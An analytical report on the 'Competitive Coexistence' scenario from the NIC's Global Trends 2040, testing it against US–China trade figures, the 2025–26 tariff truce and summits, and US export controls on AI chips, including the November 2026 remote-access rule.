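# The "Competitive Coexistence" Scenario in Global Trends 2040 and US–China Rivalry over AI

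## What the scenario says and how events can test it

"Competitive Coexistence" is one of five scenarios for the world of 2040 that the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) published in 2021 in *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World*. In it, the United States and China trade heavily with each other while competing for political influence, technological dominance and strategic advantage. *Global Trends 2040* presents each scenario as a plausible story of how the future could unfold, not as a prediction, and assigns it no probability. This scenario can be used to think about the two countries' rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI), although the NIC did not mention AI in it.

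### Global Trends and the 2021 edition

The NIC is the US intelligence body for long-range analysis. It grew out of a group of national intelligence officers whom CIA director William Colby appointed in the 1970s. USC Dornsife's *An invisible government agency produces crucial national security intelligence* says they replaced an older board that two senior officials had found too detached and academic. Since 1997 the council has published a Global Trends report roughly every four years, early in each presidential term, for policymakers drafting a national security strategy. The seventh edition is dated March 2021 and came out on 8 April that year.

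The foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* divides the report into three parts, each less certain than the one before. The first covers "structural forces" in demographics, environment, economics and technology, which the Council thought it could project with reasonable confidence. The second covers "emerging dynamics", or how societies, states and the international system respond to those forces. The Council was less confident here because these responses depend more on human choices. The third part contains the scenarios.

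Global Trends 2040 says that its scenarios "are not intended to be predictions" and that it gives the NIC's own perspective, not the official, coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies or US policy. A scenario that does not come true is therefore not a failed forecast, but readers can still compare the five scenarios with events and ask which is closest.

The National Intelligence Council's *Charting the Future Amid Uncertainty* explains that three questions shaped the scenarios: how severe the global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. In three of the scenarios, the challenges worsen gradually and the US–China rivalry largely defines international relations. In the other two, a severe shock makes that rivalry less central.

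### The causal story

The National Intelligence Council's *Competitive Coexistence* begins with a weak world economy. Countries recover slowly from COVID-19, the US–China trade war drags on, and governments tightly restrict trade and investment during the 2020s. By the late 2020s, people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, are frustrated with poor growth, and their governments return to market-driven policies. In 2031 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, meets in Canada and endorses stimulus payments, freer trade and investment, simpler taxes and less regulation. The European Union joins a new round of trade liberalisation. Russia after Putin supports the new consensus, and Brazil and India reform their economies.

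China rejects this model. It keeps its closed, state-directed system but prioritizes growth and trade. The rest of the scenario depends on each government wanting relief from the restrictions of the 2020s and concluding that it needs the other to prosper. In the 2030s the two agree to protect "their most vital common economic interests". The NIC gave no details of this agreement, such as which sectors it covers or what happens if one side breaks it.

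In the scenario, the United States and China continue their rivalry in a different form, as leaders of two "communities of common values" whose governments compete "within mutually accepted rules" for markets, resources and brand reputation. The US-led community is based on private enterprise, democracy and open information, and the Chinese-led one on state direction, autocratic control and surveillance. Large corporations manage much of the flow of trade and information. People rally behind their leaders, which eases divisions at home.

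In this scenario, war between the major powers is less likely because they are interdependent, meaning each would be seriously harmed if trade with the other stopped. Most of them pursue their goals through influence operations, corporate espionage and cyber attacks, which carry less risk than war. Both camps step in to stop small conflicts from growing, though disputes such as the one in the South China Sea still threaten economic relations. Leaders also put off hard choices on climate change, and the NIC named that as the main long-term danger to stability.

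The agreement of the 2030s is the weakest step in the scenario. Economic pain can lead two governments to make a deal, but it can also lead them to conclude that depending on a rival was the mistake. The NIC describes that second outcome in a separate scenario.

### AI and standards in the rest of the report

"Competitive Coexistence" contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "standards". The closest phrase is "technological dominance", in the opening sentence. The technologies the NIC names in the scenario are for surveillance, biometric tracking, renewable energy and carbon capture.

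AI appears in two of the National Intelligence Council's other scenarios. In *Renaissance of Democracies*, research networks in OECD countries concentrate on AI and biotechnology, and by the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in AI and several other fields. In *Separate Silos*, AI, energy technologies and 3D printing help some states make closed economic blocs viable. The council never described what AI does when rival camps stay connected.

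Two scenarios also mention technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products work together or set how manufacturers build and test them. In "Renaissance of Democracies," the democracies jointly set international standards to limit the harms of technology, including disinformation. In "A World Adrift," China concentrates on promoting its industries and setting technology standards that suit its own development. The word "standards" also appears once in "Tragedy and Mobilization," in a passage about the influence of campaign groups, not technical specifications.

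Applying "Competitive Coexistence" to AI requires borrowing from the report's thematic chapters. The National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter ties the race for technological dominance to the US–China rivalry and forecasts that "new technological leaders or hegemonies" will emerge, possibly in the 2030s. It describes "disproportionate advantages" for countries that can afford to develop and adopt AI early, but does not predict which system will win. State-led economies may be better at concentrating resources, including data, while open economies may gain from competition and creativity.

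The chapter's focus on data, under the heading "Data Will Be King", is also dated. It mentions computing power mainly as one of several things that make AI possible, but Washington's later policy concentrated on the chips that supply this power. The chapter does express doubt that any country could get its way by using technology unilaterally, because supply chains are complex, innovation spreads and rivals invest.

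The National Intelligence Council's *International* chapter argues that whoever leads in AI, biotechnology and data-driven decision-making has a "first mover advantage" and can shape opinion, gain an information advantage over competitors and prepare better for shocks. It also discusses control of key nodes such as telecommunications networks and manufacturing supply chains. A country that holds such a node can deny rivals access or coerce them, but it risks a backlash that weakens this leverage over time.

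A box in the same chapter, "Standards as a Battlespace", explains that standards bodies influence which technologies enter the market and therefore which producers gain. The United States and its allies long dominated these bodies, but Global Trends 2040 described China as "moving aggressively" to play a bigger role. The box's examples are the ethics of biotechnology, interfaces for global communication and the control of intellectual property, and do not include AI. The chapter discusses AI rules in a passage on arms control, which says that countries may struggle to agree on limits because they define AI differently, because it has both civilian and military uses, and because private companies build it.

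These passages fit competitive coexistence, but they fit the other scenarios too, since the NIC wrote them as background to all five. Competitive coexistence combines trade in whatever is vital to both economies with a contest for technological dominance. Advanced AI chips are part of both, and the NIC did not say whether the trade or the contest would prevail.

### The four rival scenarios

In "Renaissance of Democracies", open societies cooperate on research, which produces an economic boom and restores trust in government. Repression drives scientists out of China and Russia, and by 2029 China is stuck in the middle-income trap, in which a country stops catching up with rich ones.

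"A World Adrift" nearly reverses these fortunes. Debt, ageing and political deadlock paralyse the OECD countries, while China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030 and brings Taiwan to talks on unification by 2035. No country leads the world, however, because China does not want the role.

"Separate Silos" is the closest alternative to "Competitive Coexistence". In this scenario, trade disputes, job losses and threats from abroad have led states to raise barriers by the early 2030s. This causes decoupling, the deliberate separation of economies' trade, investment and technology. Blocs form around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India, consumer prices rise sharply and innovation declines. The NIC noted that many economists had thought decoupling impossible because economies depended so heavily on each other, but that security concerns drove countries to do it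 anyway.

In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global famine in the early 2030s sets off a mass movement for change. The European Union and China lead a coalition to address climate, food and poverty, and states redirect their rivalry towards those problems.

### Testing a story set in 2040

No event before 2040 can confirm a scenario for 2040, and a story with this many details will never come true in full. A G7 summit in Italy instead of Canada would not matter. What an analyst can do is compare scenarios, by asking how likely an event is under each of them. The ratio of the two likelihoods shows how far the event should shift belief from one to the other:

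odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Tight trade restrictions in the 2020s, such as new tariffs and chip controls, do little to distinguish "Competitive Coexistence" from "Separate Silos". The first scenario includes them, and the second requires them as a first step. Suppose, for illustration, that such restrictions had a probability of 0.90 under "Competitive Coexistence" and 0.95 under "Separate Silos". The likelihood ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who began with even odds between the two would move from 50% to 49% for "Competitive Coexistence".

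A recovery of US–China trade in the early 2030s, by contrast, would be discriminating evidence, meaning that it is much more likely under one scenario than under its rivals. If, again for illustration, its probability is 0.80 under "Competitive Coexistence" and 0.10 under "Separate Silos", the ratio is 8, and a recovery raises the same person's confidence in "Competitive Coexistence" from 49% to 88%. If no recovery comes, the ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, and confidence falls from 49% to 17%.

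The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a recovery had a probability of 0.30 under "Separate Silos", because even hostile blocs sometimes call a truce, confidence would rise only to 72%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, within each scenario, one event does not change the chance of the other. That is doubtful here, because very severe restrictions could make a later recovery harder. The percentages compare only two of the five scenarios, and the real 2040 may resemble none of the five.

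*Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, addresses the same problem of linking broad scenarios to specific facts. It takes up a proposal by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. Forecasters answer clusters of short-term questions that have clear answers, and together the results make a broad scenario more or less plausible. Applying this approach to "Competitive Coexistence" gives five claims to check.

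| Claim | What to look for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trade recovers after the restrictions | US–China goods trade grows for three years running while average tariffs fall | 2030 to 2033 |
| Rich democracies turn back to markets | OECD governments lower barriers to trade and investment, and the G7 endorses the change | Late 2020s; 2031 for the G7 |
| The two governments protect vital common interests | A written agreement that covers named sectors and survives a change of US president | By 2035 |
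| Two camps compete inside shared rules | Other countries buy technology from both camps, and both governments work in the same standards bodies | Each year to 2040 |
| Rivalry stays below the level of war | No direct US–Chinese fighting with substantial casualties, while espionage and cyber attacks continue | Each year to 2040 |

Some of these dates come from the NIC's text, and others are provisional choices because the text places the US–China agreement only "in the 2030s". The fourth claim covers AI and standards under one reading of "technological dominance" and "mutually accepted rules".

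Some of the claims test the scenario better than others. Peace between the two powers would be weak evidence for it, since the larger militaries also avoid direct conflict in "Separate Silos." The claims about trade and agreements distinguish the scenarios far better, but most of their dates are still in the future. The two countries could also sign a deal for a reason the NIC did not give. If each signs because the other can cut off something it needs, the outcome would match the scenario, but the motive would be closer to those in the chapter on coercion through supply chains. Such a deal may last only until one side finds another supplier.

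Events can test two of the rival scenarios earlier. "Renaissance of Democracies" requires China to be stagnant by 2029, and "A World Adrift" requires China to have the largest economy by 2030. Either scenario could become much less plausible before "Competitive Coexistence" reaches its turning point.

### How readers received it

The most direct endorsement came from Gregory Treverton, who chaired the NIC in President Obama's second term and oversaw the previous edition. In *Global Trends*, an essay for the consulting firm SMA, Treverton (2021) called "Competitive Coexistence" the scenario "closest to my bet". His version is looser than the NIC's. He expected "clubs" around the two countries, with fluid membership, much hedging, and economic ties between clubs that continue despite disputes. He did not mention a formal agreement in the 2030s.

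Treverton also thought that the report, like its predecessors, really looked five to ten years ahead, not twenty. He wanted it to examine "wild cards", unlikely events with large consequences, such as the break-up of the United States or China peacefully absorbing Taiwan. When he reread the edition that had looked ahead to 2015, he found it had done well overall but had extended existing trends in too straight a line. Reading the trade conflict of the 2020s as proof of decoupling risks the same mistake.

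Other commentaries paid less attention to "Competitive Coexistence." The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021) called the report the most explicit admission in the Global Trends series that a post-American world had arrived. The longer version in World Politics Review judged the report strongest on its four structural trends, which implies less confidence in the scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists' *Democracy 2040* (2021) singled out "Renaissance of Democracies" as the one optimistic future among mostly grim ones.

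A second review in World Politics Review, *The U.S. Intelligence Community Looks Ahead With Anxiety*, argued that even the two more hopeful scenarios assume that China and Russia are ascendant. The NIC's text does not support this. China stagnates in one of those scenarios, and in "Competitive Coexistence" a weakened Russia aligns with the G7.

In a 2012 article in *Foreign Policy*, Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock criticized the method of the whole series and asked the NIC for "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities". The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reproduces their main argument. They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance over fifteen to twenty years, but they thought that even a small gain in accuracy would be worth having. Among their examples, a 1997 statement that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010 is testable,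 while one about "global multipolarity" by 2025 is much harder to score.

Weeks after the 2021 edition appeared, Horowitz repeated the argument with Ciocca and other colleagues in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021). They wrote that scenario exercises are better at identifying possibilities than at comparing their probabilities. They cited a US government programme in which forecasters with only public sources outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions.

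The agencies had left probabilities out on purpose. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) says they avoided long-term predictions in Global Trends because they considered such predictions effectively meaningless. In Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow* (2012), the political scientist Jon Western also objected that governments change the future by acting on forecasts of it, and that precise numbers may give leaders a false sense of accuracy. He suspected that readers can learn more about the present than about the future from such reports.

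Tetlock came to see a use for both scenarios and forecasts. In 2020 he and J. Peter Scoblic wrote that scenarios are often too panoramic to be useful and forecasts too narrow (quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction*, 2020). Likelihood ratios are one way to combine the two without requiring the NIC to say how probable each scenario is. But someone must still estimate how probable each event is within a scenario, and the NIC supplied no such estimates.

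### The end of the series

No later edition has updated the scenario. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told her staff that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit that wrote Global Trends. In her letter she called it one of two "hubs for injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects", according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). She had earlier fired two senior NIC officials, including Maria Langan-Riekhof, who directed the group when the 2021 edition came out, according to PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*.

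Gabbard also scrapped the 2025 edition, which already existed in draft. A fact sheet from her office, ODNI, said her team had found that the draft violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet quotes no passage from the draft, so outsiders cannot judge the first charge. The second concerns a conflict with policy, which would not by itself make the analysis bad.

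Former officials disputed both. They believed the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, which drew on *The New York Times*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "basically offensive and wrong". A later administration could revive the series, but each edition takes months of staff work before a new president takes office.

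The agencies still publish an unclassified threat report each year. The March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), focuses on dangers "primarily during the next year".

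## Trade and agreements between the two countries since 2021

The "Competitive Coexistence" scenario depends on restrictions hurting both economies until each government concludes that it needs the other. US–China trade has fallen sharply since 2022, and the two governments have kept a truce in their tariff war since October 2025. But the United States found other suppliers for much of what it had bought from China, and the two governments agreed to the truce while threatening each other.

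### Goods trade

The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from the U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026). The official figures for 2022 come from China Briefing's *US-China Trade in Goods Hits New Record in 2022*, and the 2021 values are approximations based on the growth rates it gives. China's shares for 2021 and 2022 are also approximate and are based on national totals in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Monthly and Annual Trade Deficits See Big Gains*.

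| Year | US imports from China ($bn) | US exports to China ($bn) | China's share of US goods imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 505 | about 152 | about 18% |
| 2022 | 536.8 | 153.8 | about 16% |
| 2023 | 427.2 | 147.6 | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 440.3 | 143.3 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 308.7 | 106.0 | 9.0% |

In 2022, four years into the trade war, US imports from China came within $2 billion of the 2018 record, and China Briefing wrote that this cast doubt on whether decoupling was viable. Imports then fell by a fifth in 2023, before the large tariffs of 2025, and by 30% in 2025. Two-way trade in 2025 was 40% below its 2022 level.

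Trade picked up in mid-2026. US imports from China rose from $19.0 billion in February to $27.1 billion in August, according to the St. Louis Fed's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from China* (2026), which republishes Census Bureau data. Imports from June to August totaled $79.4 billion, 13% more than in the same months of 2025. Most of that gain reflects a very weak June 2025, when imports were only $18.9 billion. Imports in July and August alone were up 5% from a year earlier. US exports to China also recovered, as quarterly figures in TrendForce's *United States* (2026) imply a total of about $30.6 billion for April to June, compared with an average of $26.5 billion a quarter in 2025.

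China's share of US imports remained low. The United States imported $399.3 billion of goods and services in July, according to *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). If services made up about $78 billion of that, as in December 2025, China supplied between 8% and 9% of the goods. Trade also improved for only one summer, and it would take three years of growth, with falling tariffs, to count as the scenario's recovery.

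The scenario depends on the fall in trade being harmful, and it did hurt some American sellers. US exports to China fell 26% in 2025, and US exports of oilseeds, mainly soybeans, to all countries fell by a third. Yet total US goods exports rose 6% that year, and total imports rose 5%. Imports of office machinery, which includes computers and servers, rose from $210 billion to $353 billion and accounted for almost all the growth in imports. Imports of advanced technology products from Taiwan doubled to $163 billion, while those from China fell from $112 billion to $62 billion. Spending on AI data centres probably explains much of the growth in imports, little of which came from China. National totals do not measure higher prices or lost farm income, but they give little sign that the US economy cannot do without Chinese trade.

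### Chinese parts in goods from other countries

Customs statistics assign each product to a single country. If a factory in Vietnam builds a router from Chinese components, US data may count the whole value as Vietnamese. Poleg cautions in *China and Mexico shares of U.S. goods imports* that import shares do not show where every component came from. Figures for direct imports from China can therefore understate what the United States would lose if Chinese suppliers stopped selling.

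US imports from countries where goods are likely being assembled have grown fast. Between 2023 and 2025, imports from Vietnam rose from $114 billion to $194 billion and those from Thailand from $56 billion to $91 billion. Both set monthly records in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), and Vietnam's $26.4 billion nearly equalled China's total. In *U.S. Trade Deficit with China Shrinks in September*, the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, describes Vietnam as an outpost for Chinese and other multinationals.

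As a rough estimate, if Chinese parts made up 10% of the value of all US imports from Mexico, Vietnam and Thailand in both 2023 and 2025, they would have been worth about $82 billion in 2025. Counting them as Chinese imports would raise China's share of US imports from 13.9% to 16.0% in 2023 and from 9.0% to 11.4% in 2025. The share would still have fallen by about 4.5 percentage points, instead of nearly 5. To cancel the fall, Chinese parts would have had to grow from 10% to 29% of those imports in two years. Some growth is likely, because tariffs reward companies that move final assembly out of China, but a near-tripling is unlikely. The 10% is an assumption, and a higher figure would raise China's share in both years.

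### Tariffs, rare earths and the truce

Another reason the value of trade is a poor measure of dependence is that a shortage of one cheap part can stop a production line. Rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and electronics, became the main example in 2025. China refines most of the world's supply.

Trump imposed "Liberation Day" tariffs on most of the world in early April 2025. He soon paused many of them for 90 days but raised those on China, which retaliated. Within ten days, new US tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on US goods had reached 125%. In May the two governments cut these rates to 30% and 10%.

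In April China had begun to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. On 9 October it announced much wider controls, some of which applied to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed a truce. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and cut existing ones by 10 percentage points. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

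A threat to withhold an input works as leverage when the buyer would lose far more than the seller. In simplified form:

buyer's loss = monthly output that needs the input × (months to find a new supplier − months of stock)

In an invented example, a manufacturer uses $1 million of magnets a month to make $50 million of motors, holds three months of stock and needs 18 months to find another supplier. If the magnet seller cuts it off, the manufacturer loses $50 million × (18 − 3), or $750 million of output, while the seller loses $18 million in sales. If the manufacturer builds up 12 months of stock and can find a new supplier in 12 months, it loses no output and the threat is useless. As the NIC warned, the seller's leverage fades as buyers respond.

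Licences also let a government vary the pressure, because officials can approve, delay or refuse individual shipments. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels in November 2026, a year into the truce. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said in the same article that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step".

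In the NIC's scenario, both governments want more trade because they want growth, but in 2025 each mainly wanted the other to stop doing harm. The timing and terms of the truce support this reading. It came three weeks after China's October controls, whereas in the scenario years of weak growth come before any agreement. Much of what each side gave up was a measure it had just announced. The two motives overlap, because a tariff threat works only on a country that wants to sell. But they lead to different behaviour afterwards, because governments that want growth let their companies rely on each other more, while governments that fear coercion pay for stockpiles and new suppliers.

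### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The May summit produced a slogan, "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and a Board of Trade, in which officials from the two countries discuss tariffs and purchases. The White House said in September that the board had begun work. China's Commerce Ministry said the board first met on 13 November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

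In September the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. They also announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident with an AI system for an attack.

A proposal reported as $60 billion of tariff reductions would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports on each side, so the $60 billion is the value of the goods, not of the tariffs. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported no final agreement after the Shenzhen meeting. The goods covered equal about a tenth of US imports from China in 2025 and more than a quarter of US exports to China that year. If the cuts averaged 10 percentage points, for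 example, importers in each country would save about $3 billion a year.

The Board of Trade starts with "non-strategic" goods, mostly consumer goods on the US side and some farm products on the Chinese side. Neither government considers these goods vital, whereas the agreement in the scenario protects vital interests. The disputes over rare earths and advanced chips remain unresolved.

AsiaOne reported that, as of November, China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers", and the Board of Trade is to have a working group on agriculture. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump also said that trade between the countries had continued to grow, which is true only compared with the low of 2025.

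The AI statements from Shenzhen are weaker than the September channel, which both governments announced. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The second version is much narrower and could leave smaller strikes to machines. Neither version specifies what the human must do or how either country could check compliance.

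China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a proposal, not a record of an agreement, and it does not mention weapons.

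| Item | Summit | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | May | Statements by both governments |
| Truce to 10 January 2027 | September | An extension agreed by both governments |
| Tariff cuts on about $30bn of imports each way | September | A proposal by both governments, not final |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Statements by both governments |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | Trump's NBC interview |
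| Humans in military decisions that use AI | November | Bessent's CNBC interview |
| Action plan for "strategic stability" | November | Chinese Foreign Ministry, without details or dates |

There is no published, signed text for any of the AI items. The leaders did issue a joint document with Russia's President Putin in Shenzhen, but it was a "Declaration Toward Peace" that analysts called vague.

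Trump and Xi also disagree about global rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump could still accept a few limits in a bilateral deal with China. But Xi had called in July for shared international rules on AI, so the scenario's "mutually accepted rules" would have to begin as a much smaller set than China wants.

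### A first step or a pause

Those who see the truce as the start of managed coexistence can point to the new institutions. Analysts told CBS News that the September working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. The truce has also survived some strain. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead days after Washington issued a new rule on AI chips, and soon after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China called the summit "a significant step" in that context. Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk", or reduce its most dangerous dependencies, rather than decouple.

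De-risking also fits the less hopeful reading, in which each side uses the pause to depend less on the other. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, because it is trying to build its own. In Washington, a House committee report in November called for limits on investment in China's aerospace sector, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thought Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also cites analysts who expect the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in US politics to test the détente.

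The evidence so far supports the second reading on trade. The original truce ran for about a year, and the extension added only two months. The tariff plan leaves out strategic goods, and rare-earth supplies have not recovered. A truce of this kind is also likely under "Separate Silos", so it is weak evidence for either scenario over the other. The AI channel and the Board of Trade may matter more in the long run, because officials could keep using them after a tariff deal lapses, but both are too new to have a track record.

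Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they may extend the truce. Another extension of a few months would fit either reading. A multiyear deal guaranteeing supplies of rare earths or chips would be much harder to explain as a pause, because each government would be accepting the dependence it now spends money to reduce.

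## Controls on chips, computing power and AI technology

The truce between the two governments did not settle the dispute over advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of them in other countries. China is trying to do without US chips. In the "Competitive Coexistence" scenario, trade resumes after tight restrictions in the 2020s, but by the 2030s China may be making the chips it would otherwise have bought.

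### How a chip control works

An export control on chips combines a performance threshold, a list of destinations, a decision on each licence application, and enforcement. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the threshold using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Multiplying by it puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer, more precise ones.

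Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, which gives a TPP of 2,368. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area, to catch small chips that buyers could combine, and the H20 stayed below that limit too. Neither test measures how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory. That speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers users, and the H20's is very high, so the chip is more useful than its TPP suggests.

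US export controls depend as much on a chip's destination as on the chip itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a "presumption of denial" for exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The presumption also covers those countries' companies when they operate elsewhere, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same test as its parent. BIS can also require a licence for exports to a foreign organisation by putting it on the Entity List.

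Enforcement is the weakest part of the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that officials cannot track AI chips effectively at scale and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries.

### Gaps closed and reopened

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that had both high processing speeds and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that processed data just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips could reach China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as closing loopholes in the earlier rule.

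In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US controls to more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with US technology. It also extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need.

In January 2025, the Biden administration took its last step, issuing a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It exempted 18 allies and gave most other countries a limited allocation of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

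The new administration had already tightened another control in April 2025, when it effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. Three months later the administration reversed the ban. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter that Phenomenal World (2025) quotes.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the 2023 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. The seller must show that Chinese orders will not take factory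 capacity away from US customers, and the buyer must have adequate security. The chips must also pass through the United States for independent testing and would face a 25% import tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

In three years, the US government went from closing small gaps in a ban to licensing a chip far above the ban's threshold. A Chinese company planning a data centre could not rely on either policy lasting.

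### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies could also get access to the best Nvidia chips by smuggling them or by renting remote use of them in data centres, often in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US officials were assessing how widespread such renting was, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

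The amount of smuggling is harder to establish. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan says it ships to China. Much of this difference could be innocent, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them. But the prices are good evidence that AI servers reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Servers that took this route cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The prices don't show which chips the servers contained, and the 1.5-gigawatt total also relies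 on private sources and a model that the analysts sell to subscribers.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule aimed at both routes. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department normally writes chip controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

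Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, in a single data centre or several that work as one. This threshold is a small fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time.

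The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, which gives US cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries.

A third change affects foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Because a foundry often cannot tell what a chip is for, BIS has presumed since January 2025 that advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the foundry can show otherwise. The new rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show this, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad.

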